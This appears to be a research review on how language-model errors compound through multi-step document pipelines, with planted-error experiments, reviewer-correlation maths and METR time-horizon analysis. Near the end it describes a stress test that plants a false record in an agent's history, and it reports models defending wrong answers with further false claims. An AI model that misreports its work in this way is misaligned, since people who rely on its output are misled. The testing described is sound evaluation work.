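# How errors from language models compound through multi-step professional document pipelines

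## Document pipelines and the ways an error moves through them

A document pipeline is a series of steps in which each document draws partly on the one before it and the last supports a decision. Much professional work takes this form. In a bank, one person copies figures from a company's accounts into a spreadsheet that calculates ratios, a second person writes a memo about the ratios, and a committee uses the memo to decide whether to lend. In a hospital, a clinician may write a note from a consultation, and the note may then be used to write a referral letter. A hand-off is a point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. People at the end of a pipeline seldom open the first document, which saves a great deal of work but also allows an early mistake to pass through many later steps.

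Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now do part of the work at many of these steps. They produce wrong statements in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones. Whether a wrong statement reaches the decision depends on what the later steps do to it and whether anyone checks it against the original record.

### Where the models sit

Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. The publisher sells AI tools to these professions. Forty per cent of respondents said their organisation used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Among users in risk and fraud work, 86% summarised documents with it, 71% used it to assess and report on risk, and 57% used it to extract data from contracts. In law, 74% of users reviewed documents with it and 59% drafted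 briefs or memos. In tax and accounting, 53% used it for bookkeeping. Together these tasks cover a whole pipeline of extracting, summarising, calculating, drafting and reviewing, but the survey counted each task separately, so it cannot show how often one model's output becomes another's input.

The amount of checking between steps varies. A checkpoint is any point where a person, a model or a fixed rule can stop, correct or approve a document, and some pipelines have few of them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies delegated work, in which a user hands a model a series of changes to a document and may lack the time or expertise to review them. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, stresses that many real systems add verification and human oversight that the experiments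 left out. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 15% of professionals said their organisation used agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, and another 53% said theirs was planning or considering it.

### The errors models make

Most language model errors in document work can be classified as invented facts, wrong alterations, omissions or lost qualifications.

Some of the best error counts come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had two doctors compare each of 450 model-written notes, sentence by sentence, with the transcript of the consultation. A senior colleague settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 43% of these as fabrications, 30% as negations, and the rest as errors of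 context or cause. The notes also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences. The doctors judged that 44% of the unsupported sentences could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that serious omissions outnumbered serious unsupported sentences by more than three to one.

Wrong alterations change something real. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten error types for summaries of financial text, including attributing a fact to the wrong company, getting a number wrong, dropping a "not" and misdating an event. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of models on US company filings, adds using the wrong unit or scale, using the wrong fiscal year, and applying the wrong formula to correct figures.

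A lost qualification is harder to notice, because the text may still contain every fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation among others for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A small open model, asked only to paraphrase, attributed the space to the disease. Most of the five models in their main test made a text more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. Larger models also altered certainty. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the certainty in 56% of cases, though the conventions of journalism may explain some of those changes. Models also drop limits on how widely a finding applies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the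 original texts and found that three of the ten models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

Most of these errors are silent, and leave no visible sign such as a gap, a warning or a broken format. A wrong number looks like a right one. Omissions are hard to notice because a summary is supposed to leave things out, and its reader cannot tell which things. People do not agree well on when a qualification has been lost. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 annotators to judge which of two texts was more certain, the annotators agreed only weakly.

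Better models may do less damage to documents but make it harder to notice. Laban and colleagues divided the damage that models did to documents into deletion, where an element such as an ingredient or a ledger entry disappeared, and corruption, where it remained but was wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted elements. The strongest models did less damage overall, but most of it was corruption. Someone who counts the entries before and after will notice a deletion but not an entry that is merely wrong.

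Splitting the work into smaller steps can add errors. In one trial by Asgari and colleagues, the model extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note. This version produced 25 serious unsupported statements and 47 serious omissions, compared with 4 and 24 when the model wrote the note directly from a structured prompt. The trial tested only one extraction prompt on 25 consultations, so it is weak evidence about extraction steps in general.

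### A supplier's revenue

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer is deciding whether to give a supplier credit. Its policy is to refuse if the ratio of the supplier's debt to annual revenue exceeds 0.40. The supplier's accounts show revenue of €4.8m and debt of €2.4m, a ratio of 2.4 / 4.8 = 0.50, so the manufacturer should refuse. But the model that extracts the figures swaps two digits and records revenue of €8.4m. A spreadsheet then calculates 2.4 / 8.4 = 0.29, which is under the limit. A second model drafts a memo describing the supplier as sound, and the credit manager approves the credit.

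A smaller error than this swap would also have brought the ratio to 0.40 or below, because that required overstating revenue by only a quarter, to €6.0m.

The error moves in four ways here. First, the €8.4m is copied from the extraction sheet to the spreadsheet and perhaps to a table in the memo. Anyone who checks the revenue in the accounts will still find the mistake at once. But several documents now show €8.4m, and a reader may take this as confirmation, even though every copy has the same source.

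The spreadsheet then uses it to calculate 0.29, which is a derived error, meaning a wrong result correctly calculated from a wrong input. Recalculating from the same input gives 0.29 again. The number also appears nowhere in the accounts, so a checker has to know that it came from revenue and debt, and then look those up.

The memo's writer, human or model, describes the ratio in words, stating that debt is modest for a company of this size and that the supplier is comfortably within policy. The memo may not include a number for readers to look up. The writer may also give reasons for the healthy ratio, which make the false statement easier to believe.

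Finally, the credit manager acts on it, and the approval enters the manufacturer's records. A colleague who reviews the account next year may take it as evidence that the supplier is sound. By then the manufacturer may have paid out the money, so finding the mistake would no longer prevent the harm.

The table shows how much a reader who knows the debt and the policy could still infer about the revenue figure at each stage without opening the accounts.

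| How the error moves | What the later document contains | What it implies about revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Revenue of €8.4m | Exactly €8.4m |
| Turned into a derived figure | A ratio of 0.29 | Roughly €8.1m to €8.4m |
| Turned into prose | "Comfortably within policy" | More than €6.0m |
| Acted on | Credit approved | Nothing definite |

A checker can easily refute a false claim that revenue is exactly €8.4m, but an approval given without reasons contains almost nothing to test, so the checker can only redo the assessment.

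One experiment gives this picture some support. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, put wrong numbers into the first stage of a four-stage financial reporting chain and asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage without seeing the sources. The model found 72.0% of the errors present when the numbers were raw facts, 60.4% after the analysis stage, 53.2% after the writing stage and 50.9% after the review. The fall at the last stage is small and doesn't prove that approval hides errors. But the reviewer in that chain passed on a full report, including the figures, whereas a credit approval may keep none of the reasoning.

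The same experiment helps explain why a wrong revenue figure is hard to catch even in the first-stage text. Four other models, shown only that text, caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages but 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. Large changes to a percentage often looked absurd, while a wrong dollar amount could easily be plausible for a big company. The supplier's €8.4m is likewise plausible to anyone who doesn't know roughly how big the supplier is.

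### Source checks, consistency checks and laundering

A source check compares a claim with the original record it came from, while a consistency check tests only whether a document agrees with itself or looks plausible. In the supplier case, a source check means opening the accounts and reading €4.8m. A conscientious reviewer who has only the memo and the spreadsheet can recalculate the ratio, compare it with the limit and confirm that the text matches the table. The error is already in the spreadsheet, so all of these checks pass, even though comparing the memo with the spreadsheet may feel like going back to the source.

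Consistency checks can still catch many errors when a document contains information that the error did not touch. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses software to check that extracted columns from government accounts sum to the totals printed above them, as they must. If the supplier's accounts split revenue by product line and the model extracted those lines correctly, they would add up to €4.8m and expose the swap. Last year's revenue might also expose it. Neither check is possible if the sheet gives only the total.

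Source checks can find errors that careful reading misses, though the evidence here is one small case. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a paper about using models to grade other models, describes an automatic check of its own draft that traced each quantitative claim to a quotation in its source. The paper reports that five of fifteen claims failed, one because it contradicted its source and four because they were broader than the evidence. The draft's author had read the sources and was under no deadline. A source check cannot detect errors in the source itself, so it would pass a report that accurately repeats a supplier's false accounts.

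An error is laundered when it passes a checkpoint and gains credibility from having passed, though nobody compared it with its source. The credit manager who signs after reading only the memo launders the €8.4m figure. If the manager had also opened the accounts and misread them, that would be a failed source check. If the memo had gone straight to payment with no review, the error would have got through, but without the credibility of an approval. Laundering does not require bad faith. Singh and Pawar gave the reviewer in their chain no source documents and told it to check only internal consistency. They illustrate the outcome with a false cost figure for Boeing, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Later steps turn the figure into a growth rate and then a story about supply chains, and the reviewer approves the whole as sound analysis.

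*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses the word in a related sense, for models that find several web pages repeating one weak source and treat the repetition as independent support. Seven of the twelve models tested did this in 29% to 96% of cases, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three others did it in 5% or fewer. The paper's hand-off results apply directly to pipelines. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims as weak. When the next step received only GPT-4o's prose summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When it received GPT-4o's own label along with the summary, only 3 did.

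The label is a simple form of provenance, a record of where each claim in a document came from, and it seems to have preserved uncertainty that the prose left out. But the models that received labels followed them whether or not they were right. In the runs where the label was wrong, they presented 159 of 164 weak claims as established.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have used several methods to study how often errors survive in practice and which checks remove them. Mathematical models show how errors would accumulate at given rates, but the rates have to be measured separately. Experiments that plant a known error in a chain of models, or have one model edit a document many times, show exactly where the damage occurs, but the chains are simpler than those in most offices and the errors may not resemble natural ones. Spreadsheet audits and inspection experiments measure how often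 human inspectors detect errors. Studies of clinical notes and citations follow real documents, though it is often hard to establish where a given error began. Tests of automatic checks, and of people checking machine drafts, usually isolate a single checkpoint. Case reports from police forces, courts and consultancies follow an error through to its consequences, but they exist only because someone noticed the error, so they do not show how many similar errors nobody found.

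## Mathematical models of accumulating errors and repeated checks

In the simplest model, a document pipeline is a sequence of steps that must all succeed. If each of n steps fails independently with probability e, the chance that they all succeed is (1 − e)^n. Engineers call this the series rule because it describes a machine that stops when any part breaks.

Suppose a model extracts 100 figures from a company's accounts and independently gets each one wrong with probability 1%. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces the chance of at least one error to about 10%. The clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged about 29 sentences, and 1.47% of all the sentences were unsupported. If the unsupported sentences had occurred independently, about 35% of the notes would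 have contained at least one.

The rule assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair. Error rates vary because some figures are harder to read than others, but this hardly changes the result. If 90 of the 100 figures have a 0.1% error rate and the other ten have a 9.1% error rate, the average is still 1% and the chance of at least one error is 65%. The variation matters more for checking, because the ten hard figures account for 91% of the expected errors. A reviewer with time to check only ten figures should check those.

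Dependence between errors has a larger effect. Suppose the figures come in ten tables of ten, and the model's only mistake is to misread the units of a whole table, which it does 1% of the time. The average number of wrong figures is still one per 100, but the chance of at least one error drops to about 10%. When the mistake happens, all ten figures in the table are wrong but consistent with one another.

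The third assumption fails whenever someone finds an error and corrects it.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A check's detection rate is the share of the errors present that it catches. If two reviewers each have a detection rate of 60% and their misses are independent, the first leaves 40% of the errors and the second leaves 40% of those, or 16% of the original errors. If the second reviewer instead catches only a quarter of what the first missed, 30% remain. The second reviewer could still have a detection rate of 60% on the original document, because it could catch most of the errors that the first found.

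Two checks have correlated misses when they tend to overlook the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors, together they could miss anywhere from none to 40% of them, so testing each reviewer separately doesn't show how well they work together.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 25%. The average detection rate is again 60%, but extra reviewers now help much less.

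| Reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half the errors are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% |

Almost all the errors left after the second review are from the half that reviewers find hard to catch. If these are plausible wrong figures, like the supplier's €8.4m, checking them against the accounts should catch more of them than another careful reading would, because a plausible figure is no harder to compare with the accounts than an absurd one.

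Reviewers also introduce errors. If 1% of figures are wrong, a reviewer who finds and fixes 60% of them removes 0.6 errors per 100 figures. If the same reviewer also changes 1% of the correct figures to wrong ones, that adds about one error per 100, so the document has more errors after the review than before. The fewer errors a document has to begin with, the lower the rate of false corrections needed to make it worse.

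### Copies and thresholds

In the supplier case, the wrong revenue figure reached several documents. Suppose someone discovers a mistake like this in five documents and has a 90% chance of correcting it in each. The chance of correcting all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, which is the series rule applied to repair. Copies also give more people a chance to notice the error. If each of five readers has a 20% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 67%, provided they judge independently and don't take the other copies as confirmation. Branching can therefore make an error easier to find but harder to remove, whereas an error caught before the branch has to be corrected in only one document.

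Many surviving errors do not change the decision. An error in the supplier's revenue of €4.8m reverses the refusal only if it raises the figure to €6.0m or more, which puts the ratio at or below the limit of 0.40. Of the 18 ways to misread a single digit of 4.8, only four (6.8, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.8) do that. For a supplier with the same debt and revenue of €5.9m, the true ratio would be 0.407, and overstating revenue by 2% would reverse the refusal.

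The chance that a figure causes a wrong decision is the product of the error rate, the survival rate (the share of early errors that remain in the final document) and the share of surviving errors that cross the threshold. If the error rate is 1%, the survival rate is 30% and 4 in 18 surviving errors cross the threshold, this chance is about 0.07%. Over 100 such credit applications, the chance of at least one wrong decision is about 6%, far below the 63% chance of at least one wrong figure.

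Multiplying in this way assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch errors that matter and errors that don't. They may do better when only a huge error would change the decision, because huge errors look odd. They may do worse when the correct value is near the limit, because an error too small to notice can change the decision.

### Whether long chains must fail

Under the series rule, (1 − e)^n approaches zero as n grows, however small the error rate per step, so a long enough chain of model steps seems bound to fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, found some empirical support for this idea in results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had given models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long people took on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working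 time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord found that a constant chance of failure in each minute of human working time explained the results fairly well. The chance of success then decays exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the time horizon, the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so it would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, or 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

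Language models can notice and repair mistakes, and even a modest repair rate limits how far errors accumulate. Suppose each step introduces an error into a correct document with probability 1% and repairs a wrong one with probability 10%. As the chain grows, the chance that the document is wrong levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. Without repair, it rises towards 100%. This simple model treats a document as either right or wrong, but a model with four states can also represent errors that change form along the way.

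In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results. The curve puts the chance of success on a task of length t at 0.5^((t/T)^k), where T is the time horizon. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an AI agent and a person, each measured against their own time horizon.

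| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Long tasks therefore go better than the constant rate predicts, and short ones go worse. Repair would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains some evidence for the mixture. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips at a constant rate would have spread the failures more evenly across tasks. Running GPT-5 again did not help on the tasks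 it always failed, just as adding a reviewer with the same blind spot would not help.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt a constant error rate. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Under a constant error rate, difficulty should have risen across the whole range.

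The rate of failure has also fallen quickly from one generation of models to the next. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The doubling time seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of earlier METR data, found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, growth this fast makes it hard to argue from the series rule that chains of any particular length must fail.

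It's much less clear what a 27-hour horizon implies for documents. METR mostly uses self-contained software tasks that a computer can score against clear criteria, and it found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole. An agent can learn from a failed test that its program needs fixing, but a wrong revenue figure produces no error message. Models are also easier to train on tasks that can be scored automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none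 of the model-designed evaluations useful.

Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on Naam's extrapolation, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but the gap is far larger than the uncertainty ErnestScribbler found.

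Doing many short tasks is also different from doing one long task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, extracting 100 figures is closer to 100 tasks of a minute or so than to a morning's work. The useful number for such a pipeline is the length of task that a model completes at least 99% of the time, which nobody knows well. It would be about 1/70 of the ordinary time horizon with a constant failure rate, but about 1/1,200 with k = 0.6. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that their estimates of this length differ by a factor of 20. An office that wants to know how often a model misreads a figure will have to measure it on its own documents.

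### Tracing errors through a workflow

All of these formulas treat a pipeline's steps as roughly alike. A more detailed model would follow each error through the specific steps it passes. Researchers on business data tried this long before language models, and they often compared an information system to a factory, with data as the raw material and information as the product. *A Framework for Analysis of Data Quality Research* cites works from 1969 and 1983 for this comparison.

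Ballou and Pazer (1985), in *Modeling Data and Process Quality in Multi-Input, Multi-Output Information Systems*, start from a diagram of how data flow through an organisation. They give each input and process a function describing the errors it may introduce, then work through the diagram recursively to find how large the errors in each output could be. A manager can use the resulting expressions to compare quality-control procedures before adopting one.

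The spreadsheet in the supplier case is easy to describe in this way. Revenue is the ratio's denominator, so overstating it by 75% always lowers the ratio by 43%. Nobody can write such a formula for a language model that turns a spreadsheet into a memo.

The factory comparison also applies to where inspectors should be placed and how far to trust them. *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality* cites a 1982 paper by Ballou and Pazer on how inspectors' fallibility affects inspection policy in serial production. A late check can catch errors from every earlier step, but those errors may have become harder to see. In Singh and Pawar's reporting chain, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% after the first stage to 50.9% after the review. If those rates held for all errors, a single check after the first stage would remove more errors than a single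 check at the end only if more than about 71% of the errors arose in the first stage. This calculation ignores the work of correcting copied errors, which favours checking early.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the older approach to language models. Its method, REPA, uses experiments to estimate what Ballou and Pazer expected an analyst to specify. REPA covers workflows made up of agents, here meaning separate model calls with different roles, such as proposing or reviewing an answer.

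The researchers first run a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added to the input. Another model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. The researchers use many such pairs of runs to estimate two sets of weights for each agent. The first set describes how changes in the original input and in earlier agents' messages combine to change the agent's input, and the second describes how a change in the agent's input changes its output.

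To predict the effect of a new disturbance, REPA multiplies these weights along each path through the workflow and adds the results. In a made-up example with one kind of error, suppose the first agent passes on 80% of a disturbance to two others. One of them passes on 50% of what it receives and the other 90%, so their outputs change by 40% and 72% of the original disturbance. If a final agent weights the two equally and passes on everything, its answer changes by 56%. Unlike the series rule, this method allows an agent to weaken an error without removing it, and it accounts for branches that meet again.

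Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of workflow, using three of Alibaba's open Qwen models. They measured how well it ranked experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded to an error. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without modeling the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 or 0.26. It may therefore help someone choose which of two workflows to worry about, but it can't yet accurately predict how much damage an error will do.

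The experiments also show that an error does more damage when it reaches several branches. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate before the researchers added errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared. If several later steps use the same accounts extract, a false figure in it is closer to the shared case.

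In a further test, the researchers used REPA to choose one agent that would receive retrieved documents relevant to the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens. Giving them only to the chosen agent was 4 points more accurate than this for the largest model, 2 points less accurate for the smallest, and less accurate by a wider margin for the third. The test supports choosing carefully where to supply evidence. However, its inputs contained no planted errors, so it doesn't show that evidence placed there would remove an error already in the chain.

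REPA's results come from question answering with one family of models, and they varied by subject, with rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. Another weakness is that the model that scored the changes for the main comparison had information about which error the researchers had added, although it was instructed not to treat this as evidence. A later audit found good agreement between judges on factual errors, but it used a different scoring method, so it doesn't validate the earlier scores.

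REPA would also need a threshold for a pipeline that ends in a decision, because it predicts how much an output will change. A small change in a ratio can reverse a credit decision, while a complete rewording of the memo may not change the decision.

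## Experiments that plant an error and follow it through a chain of models

The formulas for accumulating errors need measured detection and survival rates. These are hard to get from natural errors, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known errors and checking every later document for them. This measures survival directly, but it doesn't show how often a model would make the same mistakes on its own, or what share of the errors in a finished document began in an earlier step.

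In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues described errors snowballing within a single answer. After giving a wrong answer, language models justified it with further false claims, many of which they could identify as false in a separate conversation. In a document pipeline, however, each step writes a new document, and later steps may have no access to the source.

### A wrong figure in a financial report

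Singh and Pawar built a chain with four roles. A researcher extracts figures from US company filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from them, a writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each receives only the previous role's text. In the experiment on detection, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, filled all four roles. The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about filings with expert answers. Of these, 140 had numbers suitable for altering.

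A program altered two or three figures in each of the researcher's texts, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without giving it the sources. At every stage, they also ran a simple matching program that compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's answers, its extracts from the filings, and the researcher's unaltered text.

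| Text | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the matching program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall came at the analyst's step, where errors in raw figures became derived errors. Both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text, although at least one method had found each of those 82 at an earlier stage.

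The 23.7% of errors counted as hidden in the final report may include some that were no longer there. The percentages count all 346 errors at every stage, so a wrong figure that the writer left out also counts as undetected. This probably happened often. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, the share of planted figures still in the text fell from 92.2% after the analyst to 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. But a writer can also drop a wrong cost figure and keep the growth rate that the analyst calculated from it, which leaves a derived error in the report with no source figure to check it against. The published results don't separate these cases, so the drop from 72.0% to 50.9% is probably an upper estimate of how much harder the surviving errors became to see.

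### Early checks and late checks

The later experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four roles and compared three versions of the chain. The first had no checks. The second ran the matching program once, after the reviewer. The third ran it at each of the three hand-offs and passed the next model a note about every figure that failed, telling it to use the corrected figure.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every hand-off |
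|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The end check differed from the hand-off checks in more than placement. It could detect an error but not correct it, because no model came after it to receive a note. The 58.4% is therefore the result when nobody acts on a check, whether the check is early or late. Singh and Pawar describe placement as the only difference, and they conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

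The end check had no means of changing the report, so the 2.3-point difference between the versions with and without it must come from variation between runs. The end-check version also scored 0.28 higher on consistency, which the check can't explain either, so the hand-off version's score, 0.51 below the end-check version's, may also be partly noise. The scorer had no access to the filings either, and a fluent report about a false figure could score better than an accurate report that left something out.

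The claim about method has even less support, because this experiment used the same matching program throughout. But in the detection results, the choice of checker made at least as much difference as its place in the chain. On the researcher's text, the matching program's detection rate was 20 points higher than GPT-4o's, about as much as GPT-4o's rate fell between the first text and the last. Among models that read the researcher's text without sources, detection ranged from 51.4% for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

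The matching program also started with the right answers, which few offices could supply. It raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. To check the supplier's revenue in the credit example the same way, it would need a trusted list that already contained the €4.8m figure, and a manufacturer with such a list would have little reason to ask a model to extract the figure. A real source check has to find the number in the accounts, and can misread it.

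Even a checker that had the correct answers would have trouble with small errors. The hand-off checks ignored differences of up to 2% to allow for rounding, and Singh and Pawar planted no dollar error smaller than 15%. Yet a 2% error can reverse a close credit decision, as in the earlier example.

### Three checks with the same blind spot

The check on the researcher's text caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the check on the analyst's text caught 51.7%, and the check on the writer's text caught 10.7%. Together, the three checks caught 76.9%, because the two later checks found only five of the 85 errors that the first had missed.

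This is an extreme case of correlated misses. All three checks used the same program with the same reference values, so if the program failed to match a figure because of the figure's units or format, running it again on a later text was unlikely to help.

Singh and Pawar model the chain as if the checks were independent. In their model an error passes through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, a piece of narrative, and finally an approved conclusion that they call invisible. They take the share of errors that each check missed as the probability of escaping to the next state, and multiply:

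0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model thus predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, but the measured figure is 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding, unit conversion and format changes.

The 48.3% is the share missed among all 346 errors, but the multiplication is valid only if it is the share missed among errors that had escaped the previous check. Most of the errors that the check on the analyst's text caught had already been caught by the check before it. If the later rates had applied to the 85 errors that got past the check on the researcher's text, the two later checks would have caught about 48 of them rather than five. The share that escaped every check was 23.1%, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Final survival was lower than 23.1%, presumably because some wrong figures dropped out of the text without being caught, as they did in the chain without checks.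 The paper compares its prediction with final survival, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

The figure of 89.3% has a similar problem. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are in prose. But only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the writer's finished text, so the last check had little to catch. Dividing each check's catch rate by the share of planted figures still present gives about 78% for the researcher's text, 74% for the analyst's and 43% for the writer's. If every catch was of a figure still in the text, prose did make errors harder to match, but the analyst's calculations made little difference.

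These rates can be used to estimate roughly what an end check could have achieved if it had been able to make corrections. The planted figure was still in the final report in 58.4% of cases. Removing between 43% and 78% of those would leave it in 13% to 33% of all cases, a range that includes the 16.2% achieved by checking at every hand-off. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether early checks beat a late check with the same powers. An early check would still have less to correct, because no other errors would have been derived from the planted figure yet.

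The paper recommends prioritizing the earliest check because the later ones caught almost nothing new, but this may undervalue the later checks. The check on the researcher's text flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet the wrong figure still appeared in the analyst's text in 70.2% of cases. That share fell to 24.6% in the writer's text, only after the next check had flagged many of the same errors again. The writer kept 35% of the wrong figures in the analyst's text when the chain had checks, compared with 71% when it had none. Repeating the correction seems to have helped, though nobody tested this by running the chain with only the earliest check.

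Another possibility is that some analysts' texts mentioned the wrong figure to correct it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this measurement problem in a team of three agents planning a trip. The researchers gave the team three false details, such as the wrong destination, and the model that scored the conversation counted errors against agents that were only reporting them. Any count of surviving errors has to exclude texts that mention a mistake only to point it out.

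In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a wrong figure, the figure disappeared, but the next model never put in the right one. Compared with no checks, checking at every hand-off cut the share of errors that survived by 44.5 points but raised the share corrected by only 27.4 points. A missing figure is still better than an unnoticed error, because a credit manager who finds no ratio in a memo will probably ask for it but won't question an incorrect ratio of 0.29.

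GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may follow correction notes more reliably. The overlap between the three checks depends less on the choice of models, since the checks themselves didn't use any.

### Wrong records in business systems

A planted error can also be a misidentified record. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested agents that look up a record and then act on it several times. A typical task is to find the account of a customer called Northwind Global, add a note to it, change its renewal date and email its owner a summary. The system also contains an account for Northwind Labs, which has a different owner. Before the task began, they inserted a line in the agent's history that gave the wrong record as the one it had already identified.

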